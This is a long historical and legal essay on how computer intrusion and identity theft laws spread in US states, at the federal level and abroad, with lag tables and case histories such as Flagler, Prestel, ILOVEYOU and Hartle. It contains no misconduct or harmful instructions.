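Florida passed its computer crime law without first losing a case in court. According to an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, the legislature voted unanimously for the statute, the first in the country, after a widely publicised fraud at the Flagler Dog Track near Miami.

Taber, who thought most reported computer crimes were nothing of the kind, called this the only indisputable one he had come across. The track used a computer to work out the payoffs on the trifecta, a bet on the first three finishers in order. The calculation was slow, and the race was often over before it finished. The gang used the delay as follows:

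1. A confederate passed the result of the race to the computer room.
2. The operator stopped the machine, subtracted a number from its count of losing bets and added the same number to its count of winning bets.
3. He restarted the machine, which worked out the payoff for the inflated number of winners.
4. The gang printed that many false winning tickets, and confederates cashed them the next day.

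The track paid its winners from the losers' money, so it lost nothing itself, but each genuine winner received slightly less than he should have. A second computer ran the same calculation as a safeguard, but the gang replaced its report with a doctored one. The investigators believed that competent auditing would have stopped the scheme.

Printing false tickets and cashing them was surely fraud already. In findings preserved in Florida Statutes' *Computer-Related Crimes* (1998), Florida's legislators conceded that other laws might cover various forms of computer crime, but called an additional statute "appropriate and desirable". Their other findings describe computer crime as a growing problem and assert that each incident costs far more than other white-collar crimes. These findings are almost word for word those of a federal bill first introduced in 1977, which Congress had not passed,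 and the wording probably came from that bill. Florida left out two of the federal findings, one on the effect on interstate commerce, which a state did not need to show, and one that computer criminals were difficult to prosecute under existing law.

The Florida act went well beyond what had happened at Flagler. It made knowingly accessing someone else's computer without authorisation a felony in itself, and a more serious felony if the offender did so to carry out a fraud or obtain property. The act also covered altering or destroying data, disclosing trade secrets and damaging equipment.

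### The spread to other states

Arizona's law took effect two months after Florida's. In California, a state senator introduced a bill in December 1978 that Taber calls the "little Ribicoff bill", after the senator who sponsored the federal bill.

| Date | States with a computer crime law |
|---|---|
| August 1978 | 1 |
| October 1978 | 2 |
| June 1984 | 23 |
| Late 1988 | 47 or 48 |
| 1990 | 49 |

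The 1984 count comes from the Library Systems Newsletter's *States enact computer crime legislation* (1984), which gives a total of 23 states but lists only 21. New York and Indiana, where Weg and McGraw won their cases, are not on the list.

The number of states with laws in late 1988 is uncertain because Nugent's figures are slightly inconsistent. He writes that 48 states had passed laws in the ten years before the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell student released in late 1988 and that shut down a national computer network. But he also says that the two most recent states, West Virginia and Maine, acted in 1989 and 1990, and that the total was then 49. If neither state had an earlier law, only 47 states had laws at the end of 1988, which is also the figure in the Phrack article. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about how fast the laws spread.

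Sources disagree more widely about when the first state law passed. Michalowski and Pfuhl's 1991 study dates the first of 48 state laws to 1975, but the evidence for 1978 is better. Florida's code traces its computer crimes chapter to a 1978 act, and Nugent, Kalat and the Phrack article all treat Florida as the first state. The earlier date would make sense if Michalowski and Pfuhl counted an amendment that added computer data to an existing theft law, of the kind Massachusetts once passed. Such an amendment does not create a separate crime, so the first-adopter lag should run to 1978.

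The state laws differed a good deal in what they punished, though the state counts treat them alike. According to the library newsletter, the first states punished only people who accessed a computer to do harm, such as damaging data or committing fraud, while newer laws covered unauthorised access for any reason. That may describe a general trend, but Florida's first act already punished unauthorised access alone. South Carolina treated a first offence of harmless "computer hacking" as a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $200 and thirty days in jail. Virginia created a separate crime of computer fraud, which covered anyone who used a computer without authority to obtain property by false pretences. Ohio added some definitions to its theft statute and one section on denying access to a computer.

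Some prosecutors did use the new laws. Donald Burleson, who worked for a Texas insurance agency, planted a program that would periodically destroy the agency's records. Three days after the agency fired him, it lost more than 160,000 records. A court convicted him under the state's new offence of harmful access.

### Seven years of federal bills

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut introduced the first federal computer crime bill in June 1977. It died in committee, and he introduced a nearly identical bill in January 1979. Taber reprints the 1979 text, which proposed two crimes. One was accessing a computer in order to defraud or to obtain money, property or services by false pretences. The other was intentionally accessing, altering or damaging a computer without authorisation. Each carried up to fifteen years in prison. The bill covered the computers of the government, of financial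 institutions and of any "entity operating in or affecting interstate commerce", which included nearly every business in the country.

The crime of unauthorised access caused the most trouble. It covered both a saboteur and an employee who played noughts and crosses on the office machine, without distinguishing between them. The definition of a computer included pocket calculators, and staff who had helped draft the bill said this was deliberate. At hearings on the original bill, Senator Joe Biden pressed a Justice Department official to promise that the government would not prosecute programmers who printed Snoopy calendars at work. According to Taber, the official spoke of the good sense of the department and the FBI but made no such promise.

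Bill Nelson, who had written the Florida act as a state legislator, sponsored a similar bill in the US House of Representatives in 1981. At the 1982 hearing, Olsen gave it lukewarm support. He complained that prosecutors had to fit "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft", and that a judge might dismiss a serious case because the old wording had been stretched too far. But he had no statistics on the extent of computer crime and admitted that he could not say a new law was "clearly needed". He offered the subcommittee a choice between a limited law, which would protect the computers of the government and federally insured financial institutions, and a broad one, which would protect all computers in interstate commerce.

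Congress created the first federal computer intrusion offence in 1984. *Computer Crimes* (Hatcher, McDannell and Ostfeld, 1999) describes the 1984 act as deliberately narrow. The act protected classified information on defence and foreign relations, the files of financial institutions and credit-reporting agencies, and computers operated for the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 widened the law and clarified its definitions. It also created the first federal computer fraud offence, which was accessing a computer with intent to defraud and obtaining something of value.

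| Clock starts at | Florida act (1978) | Federal intrusion offence (1984) | Federal computer fraud offence (1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded abuse (1958) | 20 years | 26 years | 28 years |
| First federal prosecution (1966) | 12 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Lund's appeal and Ribicoff's first bill (1977) | 1 year | 7 years | 9 years |

The clearest difference between the bills that failed and the one that passed is that the latter was narrower. It left out most of the people Biden had worried about, since a programmer who misused the office computer at a private company would no longer be committing a federal crime. The political mood had also changed. Kalat attributes the breakthrough to publicity over a real incident that seemed to repeat the plot of *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. He adds that the final law contained much of Nelson's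 language. The publicity may explain why Congress acted when it did, but not why the first act was so limited.

Congress amended the law again in 1988, 1989, 1990, 1994 and 1996. The 1996 amendments protected any computer used in interstate commerce or communications, which Hatcher and colleagues take to include every computer attached to the internet. Federal law then had roughly the reach that Ribicoff had proposed in his first bill nineteen years earlier, but with limits that his bill lacked. For example, the fraud offence did not cover a person who obtained only computer time worth less than $5,000 in a year.

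### Why legislatures acted

In *Process of Criminalization*, Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce (1988) studied how the state and federal computer crime laws came about. They found no organised opposition and little involvement by interest groups. Legislators and experts on computer crime pushed for the laws. The media were crucial because they supplied the figures on how common computer crime was and shaped the response to it. The researchers read the laws as largely symbolic, an attempt to teach a new generation of computer users that old ideas of property and privacy applied to them.

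Their finding about the media fits what Taber had seen in Parker's files, which were mostly newspaper clippings. Politicians cited statistics built on these clippings as evidence of a growing problem, and their warnings presumably produced more newspaper stories. The figures were unreliable. The institute put total losses at about $64 million up to 1975 and at $280 million by the middle of 1978. Its average loss was $450,000 a case, ten times the average that federal auditors had found in government agencies, where the median was less than $7,000. Parker told California legislators that his cases were a "biased, incomplete collection" from which nobody could work out how much computer crime there was.

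Two of Taber's examples show how the press inflated the problem. Newspapers reported that "computer experts" had stolen billions of dollars' worth of time on a supercomputer at a California research centre. The culprits were a repairman and a technician who had used a smaller machine to keep an inventory of stolen electronic equipment, and the time was worth less than $2,000. In a more famous case, Stanley Rifkin took $10.2 million from a Los Angeles bank. He learned a password by watching the bank's teletype operators, then telephoned the bank posing as one of its officers. Olsen was still citing the theft to Congress in 1982 as a computer-related crime.

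Biden and Taber both objected, although there was no organised opposition. Kalat describes considerable resistance at the federal hearings, some of it from organisations that had large computer systems and were reluctant to admit to a problem. IBM's head of data security said in 1981 that deliberate attacks ranked far below other threats to a computer. These objections may have slowed Congress, but there is little sign that they had much effect in the states.

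Michalowski and Pfuhl found that prosecutions did not surge in step with legislation. Milton Wessel, a lawyer who taught at Columbia University, told Congress during the debate over Nelson's proposals that nobody had yet been prosecuted under Florida's act. A 1996 U.S. Sentencing Commission report, cited by Hatcher and colleagues, counted only 174 convictions under the federal computer crime section since 1984, fewer than fifteen a year. Hatcher and colleagues infer that prosecutors were charging computer criminals under other statutes, at least forty of which could apply. The low numbers are consistent with a symbolic law, but they would also result if computer crimes were hard to detect or prove.

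### The case against a special law

Taber thought "computer crime" was a mistaken category. He wrote that someone who kills a person by dropping a filing cabinet on him has committed murder, not unauthorised use of a filing cabinet. In the same way, an employee who falsifies accounts on a computer has committed fraud. He argued that existing laws already covered the real crimes and that prosecutors had won a conviction in every known case. Other uses, such as games and personal calendars, were a matter for employers. He feared that investigators trained to find computer criminals would find few real ones and pursue people who played games instead.

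The legal scholar Susan Brenner later made the argument more systematically in *Is There Such a Thing as "Virtual Crime"?* She divides every crime into conduct, mental state, surrounding circumstances and harm, and asks whether any of these changes when the crime moves online. For fraud, she finds that none does, because the offender still tells a deliberate lie and the victim still parts with something of value. She cites a California prosecutor who charged an online auction fraudster under an 1872 statute apparently written for livestock auctions. She compares breaking into a computer to trespass, and breaking in to commit another crime to burglary.

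Under her test, some computer crimes fit existing offences poorly. If a thief copies a file, the owner still has it, so the harm has to be the loss of exclusive use. Stalking laws often required the offender to follow the victim physically or make a credible threat, and someone who harasses a victim online may do neither. She concludes that online stalking needs a new offence, but one built from the usual four elements.

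Brenner also considers two practical reasons for treating computer criminals differently. An internet swindler can reach thousands of people at once, while a telephone swindler must talk to them individually, and online offenders are harder to identify and bring to court. She responds to the first reason by pointing out that the law already deals with crimes of different magnitude without a separate offence for each. For example, it has no special crime of serial killing.

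The failed prosecutions are the best evidence against both writers. Taber's claim that prosecutors always won was wrong when he made it, because Lund had already won his appeal. Taber could have answered that Lund had committed no real crime, but if an acquittal proves that there was no crime, no failed prosecution could ever count against Taber's claim. Brenner's position is easier to defend because she accepts that definitions sometimes need revision, and she would, for instance, add computer time to the services that can be stolen. But Lund and Weg showed that courts could not make that change themselves in a criminal case, so her approach would still have required legislation, though perhaps only a few words.

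The reply is much weaker for fraud. Lund, Weg and McGraw had all used computer time that cost its owner little or nothing extra, which is close to the conduct Taber wanted to leave to employers. Legislators could reasonably disagree about whether to punish such use. None of the three had used a computer to cheat anyone out of money, and Nugent's survey includes no defendant who did so and escaped conviction because the state had no computer crime law.

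## Computer intrusion laws in other countries

In 1973 Sweden made it a crime to access computer records without permission, five years before Florida passed the first such law in an American state. Many other countries followed over the next thirty years, some after the prosecution of a hacker had failed and others without such a failure. Since 2001 legislators have also been able to model their laws on the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention.

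| Country | Law | What it punished | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Data Act, 1973 | Unlawful access to computer records, or altering them | Debate about privacy |
| Canada | Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1985 | Unauthorised use of a computer service | A failed prosecution, 1980 |
| West Germany | Second Act against Economic Crime, 15 May 1986 | Obtaining protected data, altering data, computer fraud | Gaps that legislators found in the criminal code |
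| France | Law 88-19, 5 January 1988 | Fraudulently entering or remaining in a data-processing system | A bill by the deputy Jacques Godfrain |
| Australia | Crimes Act amendments, 1989 | Entering or damaging a computer by telephone line | A review of federal criminal law |
| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act, 29 June 1990 | Unauthorised access to computer material, or modifying it | A failed prosecution, 1988, and Law Commission reports |
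| Japan | Unauthorised Computer Access Law, August 1999 | Entering a networked computer with another person's password or by evading its security | Pressure within the G8 |
| Philippines | Electronic Commerce Act, 14 June 2000 | Hacking and spreading viruses | The ILOVEYOU worm, May 2000 |
| South Africa | Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002 | Unauthorised access to data, or interfering with it | New rules for electronic commerce |
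| New Zealand | Crimes Amendment Act, 2003 | Unauthorised access to a computer system | A Law Commission report, 1999 |

### A hacking offence in a privacy law

Sweden's Data Act dealt mainly with privacy. It followed a public argument about computerised registers and the 1970 census, and hackers hardly came up. The Act required anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on individuals to get a licence from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board.

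Section 21 of Sweden's Data Act created the crime of "data trespass". According to *The Data Act 1973* (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1973), a translation of the Act as it stood in 1989, the section covered anyone who unlawfully accessed, altered, deleted or inserted a computer record. The penalty was a fine or up to two years in prison.

Although section 21 was part of a privacy law, the government's original explanation of the bill said it was meant to protect stored data in general, whether or not anyone's privacy suffered. This makes it easier to compare with Florida's offence. Högsta domstolen (2014), Sweden's supreme court, cited that explanation when it upheld the conviction of a police superintendent who had looked himself up in police databases. Legislators had moved the offence to the criminal code in 1998, and the court noted that the intrusion itself was the crime, whatever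 its purpose.

Section 21 therefore counts as a dedicated offence, which shortens the first-adopter lag. The lag falls from 20 years to 15 when counted from the first recorded computer abuse in 1958, and from 12 to 7 when counted from the first American federal prosecution in 1966. Neither figure means that Sweden reacted quickly to computer crime, since that was not its legislators' main concern.

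### Canada, West Germany and other early adopters

Canada passed its computer intrusion law after a prosecution failed. In the summer of 1977, the University of Alberta's computer, which served more than 300 terminals, was crashing up to five times a week. *Computer Crime* (Hébert and Pilon, 1984), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, describes how staff traced the crashes to a student named Christensen, who had been working with two others. Prosecutors charged all three with mischief and theft of a telecommunication service. The trial judge accepted that a computer wired to the telephone system was a telecommunication facility, and convicted Christensen of both crimes and a second student, McLaughlin, of only the theft.

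McLaughlin appealed and won. In July 1980 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the computer's function was to process data, not to transmit it. Justice Estey added that Parliament would no doubt have used the word "computer" if it had wanted to punish the unauthorised use of one.

The computer industry took this to mean that nothing now deterred intruders. Hébert and Pilon think that was an exaggeration, since the judge had convicted Christensen of mischief for causing a crash. But an intruder who didn't cause a crash might have escaped that charge too. According to a speaker in a later debate, recorded by openparliament.ca, Parliament created a separate category of offences for hackers in 1985, five years after the ruling and eight years after the crashes.

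West German legislators were responding to loopholes they had identified in the existing code, according to Financier Worldwide's *German balancing act between cyber-safety and cyber-freedom*. Karsten Altenhain dates the beginning of German computer crime law to the Act of 15 May 1986, which introduced several offences, including computer fraud. Legislators needed the computer fraud offence because the ordinary fraud offence, which dates from 1871, requires deceiving a human being.

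The new German offence closest to hacking was narrower than Sweden's. Until legislators amended it in 2007, it punished people who obtained specially protected data but not hackers who got in and took nothing. Germany's lag therefore ends in 1986 or 2007, depending on whether we count a law that doesn't punish entry alone. Japan likewise added computer fraud to its penal code in 1987 but did not punish unauthorised access until 1999. France punished entry from the start, with two months to a year in prison.

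Australia's federal parliament, like the American Congress, lacked a general power over crime. In 1989 it relied on its authority over telephone lines to create offences of using them to enter or damage a computer. A speaker in the Canberra region's legislature explained that this covered most hacking, since most hackers dialled in, but left a gap for local law to fill (ACT Hansard, 1990).

### The Prestel hackers

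Prestel was an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. Subscribers logged in with a ten-digit identity number and a password. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold repeatedly logged in with other people's credentials. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mostly to show off their skill.

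Prosecutors charged them with forgery, which a 1981 Act defined as making a false "instrument" so that someone would accept it as genuine. The Act was fairly modern, and its definition of an instrument included discs, tapes and other devices that store information electronically. The Act also expressly covered tricking a machine.

It was difficult to say what Gold and Schifreen had forged. Nobody had identified the forged instrument before the judge asked the prosecutor, late in the trial, what it was. The prosecution eventually answered that it was a small area of the Prestel computer's memory, while that area briefly held the number and password for checking. A jury convicted both men in April 1986.

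The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987, and the House of Lords, the country's highest court, agreed in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing something, in ordinary English, means keeping it for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later. Prestel wiped the details as soon as it had checked them. The Court of Appeal had also noted that the machine the men had allegedly deceived was the same piece of memory they had allegedly forged.

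Lord Brandon agreed with the Court of Appeal that the case was a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed for them. That court had said that getting into a data bank by a trick was not a crime, and that only the legislature should decide whether to make it one.

### From the ruling to the Computer Misuse Act

Parliament seems to have reacted quickly to the House of Lords ruling. The All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), a report by British parliamentarians, calls the pace extremely rapid by legislative standards. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a consultation paper in September 1988 and its final report in October 1989. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* became law on 29 June 1990, 26 months after the ruling. It criminalised unauthorised access, unauthorised access with intent to commit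 a further crime such as fraud, and unauthorised modification of computer material.

But reformers had begun work before the ruling. The Scottish Law Commission had published its own report on computer crime in 1987. The timing of the Act also depended partly on luck. Emma Nicholson, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill in April 1989 that ran out of time. In Hansard (1989), the official record of debates, a minister said the government was inclined to accept the Law Commission's proposals. But it left the legislation to a backbencher, Michael Colvin, who described himself as barely computer literate and attributed his opportunity to "the luck of the draw".

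Colvin's speech introducing the bill (Hansard, 1990) relied on thin statistics. He warned that Britain could become an "international hackers' haven" and put the cost of computer misuse at between £400 million and £2 billion a year, while admitting that no reliable figures existed. Of 270 cases of misuse that the government had verified over five years, prosecutors had taken six to court and won three. He concluded that the law must be inadequate. That does not follow, because organisations' embarrassment about admitting to break-ins, which he had just described, could also explain the few prosecutions.

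Colvin had a better argument in a disk that someone had posted to more than 20,000 computer users in December 1989. The disk carried a demand that they send money to a post office box in Panama and a threat to damage their computers if they did not. Police had arrested a suspect for extortion, but Colvin said the man would probably go free if that charge failed, because circulating an infected disk was not an offence.

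On the Law Commission's advice, Parliament left "computer" undefined in the Act so that courts could apply the word to new machines. This has worked well. In 2004 the All Party Internet Group asked witnesses for a case in which the lack of a definition had caused trouble, and none of them could name one.

A gap in the law of fraud lasted much longer. English courts had held that a person could not "deceive" a machine under some dishonesty offences, the opposite of what the Missouri court had decided about the cash machine. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 1989, the minister referred him to the Law Commission's three proposed offences, none of which changed the definition of deception (Hansard, 1989). The All Party Internet Group found the gap still open in 2004, two years after the Law Commission had drafted a bill to close it.

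Parliament closed the gap in the law on cheating machines with the Fraud Act 2006, which redefined fraud in general terms and did not create a separate computer fraud offence. Britain therefore took at least seventeen years to fix a known gap, but only about two to create a dedicated offence for intruders. West Germany had dealt with the same gap in 1986 by creating a computer fraud offence.

### The ILOVEYOU worm

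On 4 May 2000 an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread around the world. Its attachment was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. When a recipient opened it, the worm overwrote files, sent itself to everyone in the recipient's address book and tried to download a program that stole passwords. Investigators soon traced the worm to Manila and suspected Onel de Guzman, a former computing student.

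The Philippines had no law against hacking or spreading a virus. Prosecutors tried charges of theft and of violating a 1998 statute on "access devices", which was mainly about credit cards and account numbers. In August 2000 the Department of Justice dropped the case because neither charge fitted. By then the country had a suitable offence, but it could not be applied retroactively to de Guzman.

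President Joseph Estrada had signed the Electronic Commerce Act on 14 June, 41 days after the worm appeared. Section 33 punished hacking and the introduction of viruses with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. Bills on electronic commerce were already before Congress when the worm struck, so legislators did not write the whole Act in those 41 days. Most of it concerned the validity of electronic documents and signatures. The scandal probably hastened the Act, but a country without a suitable bill in progress would presumably have taken longer.

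In 2012 the Philippines passed a much fuller law, the Cybercrime Prevention Act. Its first five offences are illegal access, illegal interception, data interference, system interference and misuse of devices. The Budapest Convention begins with the same five offences in the same order.

### A treaty to copy from

The Convention lists crimes that every party must include in its own law, as dig.watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. Besides the five that the Philippines copied, the Council of Europe lists computer-related forgery, computer-related fraud, child pornography and copyright infringement. The treaty leaves countries some choice, such as whether to limit data interference to conduct that causes serious harm.

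The drafters could also draw on existing national laws. A comparison by the Council of Europe matches the article on data interference with section 303a of the German code, which dates from 1986, fifteen years before the treaty. Germany's offence of intercepting data dates from 2007 and helped to bring German law into line with the Convention. The Convention therefore brought together offences that some countries had already tried and spread them to others, including some early adopters.

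Lawmakers were already borrowing from other computer crime laws and bills before the Convention of 2001. Florida's legislators seem to have taken their findings from a federal bill, and Singapore modelled its Computer Misuse Act of 1993 on the British one. But the Convention offered a complete set of offences, backed by an international organisation. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that its cybercrime office in Bucharest usually helps countries to reform their laws before they join. At the end of 2025 the treaty had 81 parties, but 164 countries had used it as a guide or source. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong compared local law with the Convention and with the statutes of seven other jurisdictions before proposing new offences.

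Florida and Sweden had to decide that unauthorised access should be a crime and then work out how to define it. A country that legislates today can take both the idea and the definition from the treaty, and may do so because it wants to join or because foreign advisers have offered help. It may pass a law without any local scandal or failed prosecution. A late adopter's lag therefore depends more on political priorities and administrative capacity than on how long anyone took to recognise the problem.

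It is less clear that copying other countries' laws has made legislatures faster. In 1999, 21 years after Florida's Act, the New Zealand Law Commission was still considering in *Computer Misuse* whether the criminal law needed to change, and Parliament took four more years to legislate. The South African Law Commission invited comments on the preliminary proposals in *Computer-Related Crime* until July 2001, and South Africa had an offence in 2002. Britain had less to copy but took less than two years from consultation paper to statute.

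The date a country joined the treaty does not show when it passed its own law. New Zealand became a party in 2025, 22 years after it created its own offence. South Africa signed in 2001 but had not become a party by the end of 2025.

### Counting the countries that have followed

The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013 – 2025* (2026) and its earlier editions give the best available figures on the spread of these laws. The figures show how many of the 193 United Nations members had criminal provisions "largely in place".

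| Date | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 70 | 36% |
| January 2018 | 93 | 48% |
| February 2020 | 106 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 130 | 67% |
| December 2023 | 131 | 68% |
| December 2024 | 132 | 68% |
| December 2025 | 134 | 69% |

A state counts if it seems to have specific provisions corresponding to most of the Convention's articles on crimes, which is a stricter test than having a law against hacking. Another 47 states had some specific provisions at the end of 2025, and many of them may well punish unauthorised access. The number of states with an intrusion offence could therefore be 181 or more, because the Council had no information on some of the remaining 12.

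The count does not include the dates of individual laws. Sweden, which legislated in 1973, and a country that did so in 2012 could both have entered the table in January 2013. The count also excludes technology-neutral offences, so it does not show how many countries have no law under which they could convict a hacker. Nor does it measure enforcement. Only 104 states had most of the treaty's special powers for collecting electronic evidence, and the Council says some governments have passed laws without the regulations needed to apply them.

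Some of the changes in the counts may come from reassessment rather than new laws. The number of Asian countries with those evidence powers fell from 13 to 11 between 2018 and 2020, and it seems more likely that the Council reclassified some countries than that they repealed their laws. The Council also has an interest in the result, since it promotes the Convention and helps to draft the laws it counts. In its activity report, the Bucharest office presents the rise from 70 to 134 as an effect of its own work and describes these laws as "in line with" the treaty, but the survey says they are not necessarily fully in line with it.

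Even so, the figures give a rough date for the spread of these laws. The number of states counted passed half of the UN's membership between January 2018 and February 2020, at least 45 years after Sweden's Act and 16 years after the Convention opened for signature. Simple access offences must have reached half of the world's states earlier, but the survey cannot show when.

Africa accounts for the largest share of the increase since 2013, rising from 6 states to 34. Europe had less room to grow and went from 38 to 46. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013 – 2023* (2023) reported that reform had sped up since 2018, and the latest edition repeats this, but only four states have joined the list since January 2023. The survey mentions draft laws that stay pending for years or that governments abandon, and many of the countries with such drafts are probably not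 yet on the list. Some of the missing countries may also have been waiting for the UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which opened for signature in October 2025.

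## Identity theft

Identity theft is the use of another person's details, such as a name and Social Security number, to get credit or goods or to commit another crime. Arizona made it a felony in 1996, Congress created a federal offence in 1998, and 44 American states had specific laws by the end of 2001. Several other countries followed between 2003 and 2014, while the United Kingdom relied on a general law of fraud. Before these laws, American prosecutors could convict many identity thieves, usually of cheating a bank or lying to a government office, but the law often did not treat the person whose name the thief had used as a victim.

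### Choosing 1992 as the start

Impersonation is old, and its modern form has no inventor or launch date. In the late twentieth century, lenders increasingly gave credit to strangers on the basis of database records, so anyone who knew a few facts about a person could borrow against that person's good record. *Identity Fraud* (1998), a briefing by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes thieves who got those facts by street theft, by using computerised databases or by bribing employees who handled personnel files. Shops used the same kind of data to confirm customers' identities and grant "instant credit".

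The best available starting point is 1992, the earliest year for which the GAO found a count of consumer reports. The fraud victim department at Trans Union, one of the three national credit bureaus, received 35,235 inquiries in 1992 and 522,922 in 1997. About two-thirds concerned identity fraud, and the rest came from people taking precautions. The company attributed the increase partly to its own growth and publicity, so the figures exaggerate the rise in crime. Still, they suggest that thousands of people were already reporting identity fraud in 1992, enough for an observer at the time to notice.

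The 1992 date may reflect the question Congress asked. The legislators who requested the briefing wanted to know how much identity fraud had grown over five years, and a five-year series ending in 1997 starts in 1992. The fraud is surely older, so a lag counted from 1992 is a minimum. Government records would give a later start. The Postal Inspection Service began tracking the relevant cases in fiscal year 1995, and the Secret Service began tracking identity takeovers only in October 1997, more than a year after Arizona passed its law.

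### A victim without a crime

In April 1994 Bob Hartle, a factory worker in Iowa, learned that his mother's new husband was living under Hartle's name. According to Phoenix New Times' *Bob Hartle's Identity Crisis*, the man was a drifter called Scott Gilbert. Gilbert had sent for copies of Hartle's Social Security card and birth certificate, used them to get driving licences, and run up more than $100,000 of debt.

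A Phoenix detective refused to take a report because Hartle was not legally the victim. Gilbert had bought a motorcycle on credit, so Hartle then asked the dealer to complain instead. But the dealer had taken the motorcycle back and resold it for more than Gilbert owed, so he had lost nothing and was not a victim either.

Federal prosecutors took up the case after a senator's office pressed them. Gilbert pleaded guilty to two federal charges and received 17 months in prison, then four more years for perjury under Arizona law. He had committed the two federal crimes under a false name other than Hartle's, and the perjury was an offence against the state. Existing law was therefore enough to imprison Gilbert, but none of these offences was legally a crime against Hartle. Even after a federal investigator wrote to explain the impersonation, a mortgage company advised Hartle to get credit counselling.

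Federal law had a similar gap. The GAO identified three statutes that came close to covering identity fraud. They dealt with identification documents, "access devices" such as credit cards, and false use of Social Security numbers. Possessing five false identity cards with intent to misuse them was already a federal crime, but merely possessing a list of a thousand names, birth dates and Social Security numbers generally was not. *Identity Theft* (1999), a report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, adds that most criminal statutes treated only the government or the financial institution as the victim.

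Financial institutions had limited reason to ask for a new offence of identity theft. In 1997 the Federal Reserve judged that this kind of fraud probably made up a small part of overall fraud losses and did not threaten insured banks. Visa and MasterCard put their total fraud losses at about 0.1 percent of transactions.

The people impersonated suffered in other ways. GAO's *Identity Theft* (March 2002) analysed 94,100 complaints that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had received in 23 months. More than 7,000 mentioned a refusal of credit or other financial services, and nearly 1,300 alleged that the victim had been criminally investigated, arrested or convicted. Complaints about identity theft often reached police officers who thought the caller had nothing to report, whereas complaints about lottery swindles in the 1860s had reached the Post Office, which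 had its own reasons to want a law.

### Arizona's law and its rival

Hartle took his complaint to the Arizona legislature, where Representative Tom Smith sponsored a bill. The governor signed it in April 1996, two years after Hartle discovered the fraud. The law made it a felony to take another person's name, birth date or Social Security number without consent, with intent to use the identity for an unlawful purpose or to cause that person a financial loss. Arizona's current statute, *Taking identity of another person or entity; classification*, also covers buying, recording or possessing the information, and applies even if nobody loses money.

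In 1993 Mississippi made it a misdemeanour to obtain goods or services by a false statement about one's own or another person's identity, Social Security number or other identifying information. GAO's *Identity Theft* (June 2002), its second report with that title, describes this as possibly the country's first identity theft statute, though Arizona's usually gets the credit. The heading of the Mississippi statute, however, referred to false pretences.

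Arizona is a better choice than Mississippi for measuring the first-adopter lag. Mississippi's 1993 law punished one kind of lie told to obtain something of value, which is a form of ordinary fraud. It also covered swindlers who invented a name and so impersonated nobody. In 1998 a Mississippi senator proposed to amend the law with *Senate Bill 2614*, which he said would "create the crime of taking the identity of another person". This suggests he thought the state did not yet have such a crime. Counting the 1993 law would shorten the first-adopter lag from four years to one.

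Unlike the early computer crime laws, which had produced few prosecutions, Arizona's identity theft law was used quickly. By February 1998 the police had sent prosecutors 142 cases, and prosecutors had filed 89 in court. Nobody had yet brought a case under California's law, which had taken effect only that January.

Some police officers were evidently slower to change. In Phoenix New Times' *An ID Ahead of Its Time*, written after the federal act had also passed, a retired couple describe going to four police precincts after someone used their names to buy a $2,200 computer. An officer told them that the shop was the victim, although they counted as victims under the statute. By then prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had received 362 identity theft cases since 1996, taken 113 to court and won 96 convictions.

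### The 1998 act and the rush of state laws

Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona introduced a federal identity theft bill on 21 March 1997, according to ProPublica's record. The *Identity Theft and Assumption Deterrence Act of 1998* became law nineteen months later, on 30 October 1998. The first federal computer crime law came seven years after the first bill on that subject.

The act made it a crime to knowingly transfer or use another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority, intending to commit or assist a federal crime or a state or local felony. A means of identification was any name or number that could identify a specific individual, alone or with other information. The definition listed birth dates, passport numbers, fingerprints and voice prints, long before legislators proposed extending identity fraud laws to deepfakes. The basic maximum sentence was three years in prison.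 It rose to fifteen if the offender obtained $1,000 or more within a year, and to twenty if the offence assisted drug trafficking or accompanied a violent crime.

The new crime overlapped heavily with old ones. The Sentencing Commission found that prosecutors already charged much of the same conduct under existing fraud statutes, and it counted about 180 federal crimes that could involve a violation of the new provision. The strongest argument for the act was the one the FTC had made to the Senate, that consumers needed formal recognition as victims of crime, with a right to restitution. The act also required the FTC to log victims' complaints and refer them to credit bureaus and the police.

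The 1998 offence covered transferring or using other people's details, so someone who had only collected them did not commit it unless prosecutors could prove an attempt or a conspiracy. Congress added possession to the offence in 2004.

State legislatures moved even faster than Congress. The GAO's June 2002 report gives these figures, which come from the FTC:

| Year | States passing a specific law | Running total |
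|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 1 |
| 1997 | 2 | 3 |
| 1998 | 5 | 8 |
| 1999 | 22 | 30 |
| 2000 | 9 | 39 |
| 2001 | 5 | 44 |

The count lists Mississippi under 1998, the year it strengthened its law. Of the six remaining states, five had laws that covered some of the same conduct. The sixth, Vermont, was still collecting data; it was also the last state without a computer crime law.

More than half of the states had a specific identity theft law by the end of 1999, three years after Arizona passed its law. Only 23 states had computer crime laws nearly six years after Florida passed its own. The federal act probably helped, since it gave legislators a definition to copy just before their 1999 sessions began. But the same publicity could have prompted both Congress and the states to act. The legislative calendar also exaggerates the surge, because the legislatures of Arkansas, Nevada, North Dakota,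 Oregon and Texas then held regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their first regular session after the federal act was in 1999.

### Two extra years in prison

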